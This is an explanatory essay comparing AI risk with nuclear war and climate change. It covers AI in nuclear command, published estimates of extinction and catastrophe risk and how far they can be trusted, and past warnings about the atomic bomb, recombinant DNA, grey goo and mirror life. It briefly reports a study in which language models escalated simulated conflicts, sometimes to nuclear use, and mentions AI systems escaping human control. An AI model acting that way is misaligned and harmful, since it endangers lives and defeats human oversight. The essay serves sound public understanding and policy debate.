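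Miller's complaint about speculative machines does not apply to the accumulative view, because that view does not depend on a forecast of superintelligence. The cyberattacks and flaws in cryptography that testers found in 2026 make parts of Kasirzadeh's story more plausible, because they show that AI can weaken systems that many others rely on. But they are not evidence that the damage is accumulating faster than people can repair it.

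### AI in nuclear command

AI could also make an existing danger worse. The clearest example is nuclear command, the network of sensors, communications and people a country uses to detect an attack and order a response. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, which leaves leaders only minutes to decide. Armed forces therefore want software that sorts data quickly.

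Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers on global catastrophic risk, identify six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely when countries use it in, around or against nuclear weapons. Software in the nuclear command system might misread a harmless event as an attack. AI in the surrounding conventional forces might speed up a battle until commanders lose track of it. A country might also use AI against an enemy's arsenal, for instance to find missiles the enemy thought were safely hidden.

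In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND paper, Geist and Lohn explain that nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If a government believed, even wrongly, that an enemy's AI could track its submarines and mobile launchers, it might decide in a crisis that it had to launch its missiles before they were destroyed. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought AI might eventually make nuclear war less likely, because a fallible machine could still make fewer mistakes than people. Lohn warned that countries might feel pressure to use AI before it was ready.

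Both outcomes are possible in the simple model of false alarms. Take the case of one serious alarm every ten years, of which one in a hundred would lead to war (0.1% a year), and suppose that better software makes alarms five times rarer. If officers stay as sceptical as before, the risk falls to 0.02%. But they may come to trust a system that is almost never wrong. If one alarm in ten would now lead to war, the risk rises to

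1/50 × 1/10 = 0.2% a year.

The chance of at least one war by 2100 would then be about 14%, up from 7%, even though the machine had improved. The numbers are invented, but they show why the software's accuracy does not settle the question. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted his computer partly because he knew the warning system was new and unreliable.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is welcome, but it covers only the final decision. A president who gives the order may still be acting on a warning that software produced from data no person has had time to check.

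There is little evidence on how language models would behave in such a role. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models play the governments of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations out of date, and no armed force is known to have given a language model such power. AISI's tests in 2026 did not cover nuclear command, so they provide little evidence on whether an AI could break into it.

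The usual sceptical objections have little force here. Nuclear weapons already supply the physical means, a military can install software long before the rest of the economy adapts to it, and the AI need not be superintelligent. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but they agree that an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions, and that a flawed and rather stupid one would be more likely to do so. Any deaths would count as deaths from nuclear war, but in the example above, AI accounts for half of the yearly risk of war even though it could not kill anyone by itself.

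## What numbers have been put on these risks, and how far can they be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity range from far below 1% to more than 10%. Each is the judgement of a person or group, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the figure. The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods.

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri,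 Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts. The other entries in the table come from a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* and from Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

| Danger | Who made the estimate | When | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 10% |
| AI | Tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
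| AI | Tournament | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| AI | Follow-up to the tournament | 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, worried group 20% |
| AI | AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI | Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
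| AI | Panel of 272 experts | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or vast social harm | By late 2030 | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| AI | Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Nuclear war | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons | Tournament | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.074%, nuclear experts 0.55% |
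| Nuclear weapons | Tournament | 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 4%, nuclear experts 8% |
| Climate change | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | *Lancet* Commission | October 2026 | Extinction | By 2100 | No figure; not on its list of extinction threats |

Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The figures also allow for the precautions he expected people to take. If he had assumed that people would do no more than they were doing in 2020, he would have put the risks substantially higher.

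### Catastrophe and extinction put the dangers in a different order

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, as Hadshar points out in a summary written with the institute. For extinction, they thought AI about five times as likely a cause as nuclear weapons. The two answers are consistent because thousands of warheads already exist, while the AI that most forecasters feared had yet to be built, but a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Dividing the median forecast for catastrophe by the median for extinction suggests that superforecasters expected about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. These ratios are rough because the two medians may come from different people.

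The experts' figures put AI ahead of nuclear weapons on both outcomes, but they are weaker evidence about the ranking than the superforecasters' figures, which all came from the same 88 people. About thirty AI experts gave the figures for AI, and 13 nuclear experts gave those for nuclear weapons. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

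Killing more than 10% of humanity would mean over 800 million deaths. In the Rutgers famine study, a war between India and Pakistan would kill far fewer people than that with 100 small weapons, but more with 250. Forecasters therefore had to decide whether to believe the models of nuclear winter, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists this as a major source of disagreement. The nuclear experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe but seven times theirs for extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

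Forecasters also disagreed about which past events to count. Most took the historical rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team wrote that such choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

The superforecasters' 4% also looks low beside the two quantitative models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war between 2022 and 2100 would be about 54%, which is consistent with the 4% only if roughly one such war in thirteen killed a tenth of humanity. This could be so if the more optimistic soot studies are correct, because even the largest war in the Rutgers study directly killed 360 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. Otherwise, either the models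 overestimate the risk or the superforecasters underestimate it.

The tournament had no question about the probability of a climate catastrophe, and its threshold would be a poor fit for climate change. Bressler estimates that 4.1°C of warming would cause 83 million extra deaths. That is about a tenth of the number needed to meet the threshold, and the deaths would be spread over eighty years, not the five that the threshold allows. A danger that kills steadily could therefore do enormous harm without counting as a catastrophe under this definition.

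### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In its October 2026 report, the *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health compared AI, nuclear war and climate change with ordinary causes of illness. It measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The commission looked for threats that could cause the loss of at least a billion of these years between 2025 and 2100 and that policy could still reduce. It calculated the avoidable loss as the gap between the best and worst plausible futures. A billion years is equivalent to about two COVID-19 pandemics, according to *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026).

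The commission chose 17 threats, but saw "extinction potential" before 2100 in only two: malicious AI, including its use to make biological weapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also end humanity in theory, but the commission left them out because it judged them too unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, a kind of organism nobody has created yet, because it was too early to quantify the danger.

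Climate change is among the other 15 threats, with obesity, smoking and poor education. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that people would lose about 1.89 billion more years of healthy life by 2100 if emissions grow than if they are low. It also reports that the commission saw a risk of extinction from climate change only in later centuries. The avoidable burden of obesity is 23.1 billion years, about twelve times as large. This does not make obesity a greater danger to civilisation, because its victims fall ill at different times and the rest of society keeps functioning.

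The category of malicious AI is also broader than its name suggests. In the passages Cribb quotes, the commission includes systems that escape human control while pursuing their own goals, which could happen without anyone intending harm.

The commission had no historical record of extinction to use, so it turned to forecasters. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the commission's estimates of extinction risk from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, to the 2022 forecasting tournament. The commission therefore provides no independent support for those numbers, which were four years old when it published them. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

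A rough calculation converts these probabilities into the commission's unit, years of healthy life. If 8.2 billion people died and each lost about 40 years of healthy life, the total loss would be 328 billion years. At the superforecasters' probability of 0.38%, the expected loss is about 1.2 billion years, somewhat less than the avoidable burden of climate change. At the AI experts' 3%, it is 9.8 billion, about five times that burden. Whether AI or climate change ranks higher on this measure therefore depends on which forecasters one believes. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and counting those lives would give extinction far more weight.

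### A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030?

The 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran three rounds and asked about 24 AI risks.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design. They gave a reckless race between developers or states 16.6%. Even if people took practical countermeasures, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

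The MIT researcher Neil Thompson called the estimates "incredibly worrying" in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). He said people in nuclear power or aviation would consider risks that high intolerable. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

This study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it meets any of several criteria, including more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a social harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in the United States in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A cyberattack that did as much damage would count as catastrophic even if nobody died. The $100 billion threshold is only about ten times the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack.

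The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would equal about $13 trillion, or 130 times the $100 billion threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equally severe and that experts may have focused on different ones. The 21.5% therefore can't be divided into a chance of mass death and a chance of a large financial loss. It also can't be compared with the tournament's 3%, which is the estimated chance that fewer than 5,000 people will be left.

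The 24 risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

If every catastrophe fell under the highest-rated risk as well as some of the others, the chance would be only 21.5%. The study does not show where the actual chance lies between these figures.

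Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas the tournament reports medians. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. A few very worried people can raise the mean a lot, yet they may not show up in the median. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe and use 10% only as a reference level, two qualifications that a headline about a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves out.

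### Researchers, insiders and the Doomsday Clock

Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within a hundred years. The mean was about 14%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and no one knows whether the others were more or less worried.

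The survey also showed that wording can matter a lot. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost seventy years, answers about extinction are unlikely to be precise.

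Some people inside AI companies give higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Anderson notes that this is over three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole century. The gap is wider when the periods are closer in length. The same experts gave a 1.1% chance of extinction by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate for ten years is at least nine times theirs for 28.

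Anderson also lists Amodei's estimate of 25% and Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation". Company insiders may have evidence about unreleased models that outsiders lack. But a number alone does not show whether it is based on such evidence or on a general feeling about the technology, and the outcome Amodei describes is too vague for anyone to check whether it has happened.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe, but the clock doesn't give a probability. Scientists, including some who had worked on the atomic bomb, founded the magazine in 1945. Its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) set the time at 85 seconds to midnight, down from 89 the year before and the closest ever. According to PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026), the reasons were nuclear war, climate change, the potential misuse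 of biotechnology and AI without adequate controls.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) explains the part AI played in the decision. The main concerns are the use of AI in nuclear command, in the design of new pathogens and in the spread of false information. The paper does not mention superintelligence, and it describes AI mostly as making other dangers worse or harder to deal with.

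Midnight on the Doomsday Clock doesn't stand for a particular date or death toll, so nobody can convert the four seconds into a change in risk. The clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though the superpowers came close to nuclear war. Its setting reflects how alarmed a group of experts is when it meets, so it can't be used to rank AI against climate change, though it is useful as a warning.

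### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The tournament also had questions that would be settled within a few years. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. Four of them were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did far better than most participants had expected.

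| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, giving each actual result two to four times the probability. If the questions were independent, the outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably be wrong on every question, and the results are closer to one piece of strong evidence than to four separate pieces.

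Participants were too cautious about some technologies and too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed recent trends would continue. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical participant's answers, but not clearly more accurate than that rule.

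The institute then found that the most accurate people didn't hold different views about extinction from the rest. Correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results so far don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better figure.

Earlier evidence had seemed to favour the lower estimate. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it scored participants on how well they predicted one another's long-range forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risks of extinction by AI. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top five AI experts. But Hadshar cautions that superforecasters are a small social group who had often discussed forecasts together. They may have scored well because they knew how their colleagues thought, which is a different skill from predicting what AI will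 do.

The underestimate of AI progress still matters for the extinction figures, since some forecasters gave low risks partly because they thought powerful AI was far away. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that would change the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

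If faster progress has made AGI by 2070 much more likely, both groups should now be more worried by their own reasoning. They would still disagree, because superforecasters who assumed AGI gave a lower risk than experts gave without that assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do to people, which results on a mathematics test cannot resolve.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

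In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such numbers at all. They say a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic needs either relevant past cases or a reliable theory. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents. Astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and nobody has a theory of how technology and governments will develop.

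Narayanan and Kapoor call what remains "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a forecaster's hunch is good enough.

In the figures that Hadshar collected, the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI over roughly a century runs from 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. The nuclear estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected run from 0.005% to 1.58%, a factor of about 300. Some of the spread comes from different definitions, but people estimating nuclear risk, who had decades of evidence to draw on, disagreed much less.

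Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement over AI. In the 2023 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. They were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So part of the disagreement is about how soon serious harm will come and what form it will take.

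Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions would not show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using a common scoring rule, that the first was better.

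That number applies when the two forecasters answer different questions, because chance differences between the questions then hide the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and about 800 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%. The accurate forecaster would expect about four of those 800 events to happen and the exaggerator would expect eight, a difference large enough to notice. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody has hundreds of dangers comparable to extinction by AI on which to test a forecaster.

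They also suspect that the published figures are too high, since people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting it. They acknowledge opposite biases but set them aside, arguing that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That argument is about who should have to justify a policy, and it gives no reason to think the true probability is low.

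Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that forecasting specialists deserved more trust than AI experts. The questions resolved since then do not support that, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the AI experts did better on questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that people would treat the tournament's medians as a starting point for later estimates. In 2026 the *Lancet* Commission went further and used the medians themselves.

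Defenders of forecasting reply that the alternative is to describe risks in words, which people interpret even more differently than numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize such estimates, use the episode to show that officials misread probabilities, but without the number nobody would have known how unusual her optimism was. They also found a number useful for explaining their own view, saying that 15% is about a thousand times more than they would call optimistic, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

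Forecasters can also use numbers to record how their beliefs change as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is a good argument for forecasting wars, where troop movements provide evidence and the outcome is soon known. It is a weaker argument for forecasting extinction, though forecasters could use the same method to track the warning signs people expect before a catastrophe.

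The critics' case is strongest against using these estimates in cost-benefit calculations, because a government could justify almost any policy, from doing nothing to halting AI development, by choosing its forecaster. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the lowest estimate, 0.0005%, means 41,000 expected deaths in about a century, fewer than heat may kill in two typical months. The AI experts' estimate of 3% means 246 million.

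Funding decisions should also depend on more than a risk's probability. When the institute asked how to spend an additional $10,000 on preventing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI risk, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI risk as underfunded. When superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet working on any of the risks, they ended up giving the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI risk.

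Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, they can't easily be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy expected to work if the risk is negligible should also have to work if the risk is high.

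## How well have dangers been foreseen before a technology existed?

Scientists have warned about several technologies before they existed or while they were brand new. Four cases are well documented: the atomic bomb, the joining of genes from different species, self-replicating machines and mirror life. These cases show how much people could know in advance, and how hard it was at the time to tell a good warning from a bad one.

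### Nuclear weapons

Scientists knew that atoms held enormous energy decades before anyone could release it. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator to explode (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities.

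Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, thought this was fantasy. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused one. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the energy going in was larger than the energy coming out by a factor of

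(100,000,000 × 1,000,000) / 17,000,000 ≈ 6 million.

The remark irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, and he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which Rutherford's laboratory had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. Szilard imagined an element that released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each new neutron could set off another reaction, so the number of reactions would double at every step. At the 80th step, about 10^24 atoms would react, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

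Szilard began filing patents in 1934 and assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty so that nobody could publish the idea or turn it into a weapon. A historian interviewed in 2014 for MIRI, an AI safety institute, said that physicists of that generation had started using patents to keep control of their work, but that secret patents were unusual.

The patent had a large gap, because Szilard did not know which element would work. He suggested beryllium, which does not work, and relied partly on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. A careful reader in 1934 would have had good reason to ignore him. In the last days of 1938, after another candidate had failed, Szilard himself asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

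That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, releasing about 200 million electron volts. Szilard cabled London in late January, asking the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

Badash and colleagues explain why fission surprised almost everyone. The optimists had hoped to make known reactions more efficient. Physicists did not believe that an atom could break into large pieces, because forty years of experiments had chipped off only small particles. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking up this way, but physicists ignored her. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had by then split uranium without realising it.

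Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. By his account, Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, meaning about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die. In March and April 1939, teams in Paris and New York measured between 2 and 3.5 new neutrons for each fission, enough in principle for a chain reaction. The Paris team published its results, and secrecy took hold only after war broke out.

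Many physicists still thought that if anyone made a bomb, the next generation would. The United States used two six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Szilard's warning was accurate, but it helped to start the American project instead of preventing the weapon, because he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one first.

Warnings about the atomic bomb were right, but other nuclear warnings were wrong. In 1903 Rutherford joked that an experiment might set off a wave of explosions through all matter, and people kept repeating the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" could blow up the universe. During the Second World War, physicists had to calculate whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which no bomb has done.

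### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When a student from his laboratory described the experiment at a workshop, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

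The fear combined facts already known separately: SV40 caused tumours in animals, *E. coli* lived in people, and bacteria exchanged genes. But there was no evidence that the combination would make anyone ill. Some early polio vaccine had accidentally contained SV40, and the several million people known to have received it showed no sign of extra cancer. At a meeting in January 1973, experts reviewed the known viruses and found no proof that any of them caused cancer in humans.

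Scientists' ability to make the new combinations was much less in doubt. By mid-1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut the same way. The warning therefore came when a few laboratories already had the technology and it was about to spread to many more.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that many scientists protested but all of them complied.

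About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA experiments under strict guidelines. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky later noted that nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules requiring stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH for most of this period, recalls about five years of angry argument in Congress, the courts and town meetings.

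Tests then reduced the fear. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The standard laboratory strain also survived poorly in the human gut. The NIH loosened its rules slowly at first, then rapidly in the early 1980s. By 1982 people with diabetes could inject human insulin made by bacteria. The caution probably delayed research by two or three years at most.

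Laboratories around the world did these experiments for decades under much looser rules and caused no known cancer epidemic. So although people can always credit precautions when a feared harm does not happen, that explanation is weak here. Berg's committee was wrong about the danger of cancer, or at least greatly overestimated it.

The committee's other concern, about drug-resistant germs, has lasted better. In a July policy on high-risk research, the United States Government (2026) barred federal money for experiments that make biological agents substantially more dangerous. The ban covers experiments that make a germ resistant to useful drugs, which closely resemble one of the two kinds that the committee wanted to postpone in 1974.

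### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the phrase "grey goo" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines the size of bacteria that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms one at a time. If such a machine escaped and could feed on ordinary plants and soil, its copies might consume the living world within days.

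He based the speed on the arithmetic of doubling. A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would double 36 times in ten hours, giving

2^36 ≈ 69 billion machines.

Drexler wrote that replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of materials long before. *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so by the same calculation one bacterium's descendants would outweigh the Earth in about 44 hours, but they always run out of food first. The calculation shows how quickly a replicator could spread in ideal conditions, but not whether anyone could build one that found such conditions outdoors.

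Drexler's main evidence that tiny machines could build things came from living cells, whose ribosomes are molecular machines that assemble proteins from instructions. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied in 2001 that a mechanical arm could not place atoms freely, because its own atoms would take up too much room and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes manage without such arms. This was a fair defence of molecular machines in general, but ribosomes work in water on a limited set of ingredients, so they did not show how to make a hard, dry machine that could consume a forest.

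People responded mostly with arguments, guidelines and studies. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in 2000 that scientists should give up some research. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines against machines that could replicate in the wild. In 2003, as newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology.

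The two academies reported in July 2004 that they found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. They advised regulators to focus on more immediate problems, especially tiny manufactured particles that workers might breathe in.

Drexler had revised his own view a few weeks earlier. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories using molecular machines would not need free-moving replicators. A fixed desktop machine, supplied with special chemicals, would be simpler and more efficient. Grey goo could then hardly arise by accident, because somebody would have to design it deliberately and with great effort. They did not call grey goo physically impossible. Drexler told an interviewer that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

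Forty years after the book, nobody has built a self-replicating machine of this kind. The 2004 verdict has held up, but it was a judgement that there was no known way to build one. Rutherford's 1933 verdict was of the same kind, and it stopped being true within about five years.

### Mirror life

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images and, like a pair of gloves, not interchangeable. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. In a mirror organism, these molecules would all be reversed. Evolution cannot produce one, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might be able to build one.

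In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm" (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria or respond too weakly. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria. The scientists could not rule out a worst case in which these bacteria spread through many ecosystems and fatally infected a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

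Experiments support some of this. Researchers have made mirror proteins and found that they resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could also find enough food, even though most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. They say that *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, that such nutrients are common enough in many places, including inside animals, and that engineers could give mirror bacteria the ability to digest ordinary sugar.

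Nobody has studied a mirror cell, because none has ever existed. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay that supports taking the warning seriously, points out that mirror bacteria might be much less dangerous than predicted, or not dangerous at all. Each step in the argument for danger could hold in tests on single molecules and still fail in a living animal.

The route to building a mirror cell is fairly clear, though long. Scientists can already make large mirror proteins and mirror DNA more than a thousand units long. Other teams are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from non-living parts. If they succeed, and if chemists can make mirror versions of all the parts, the same method should produce a mirror cell. The group behind the 2024 warning thought this was at least a decade away. Two of its members estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, and RAND's *A Policymaker's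 Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gave the same range. The estimates are not independent, because Matthew Nicotra, one of the RAND guide's five authors, also signed the 2024 warning.

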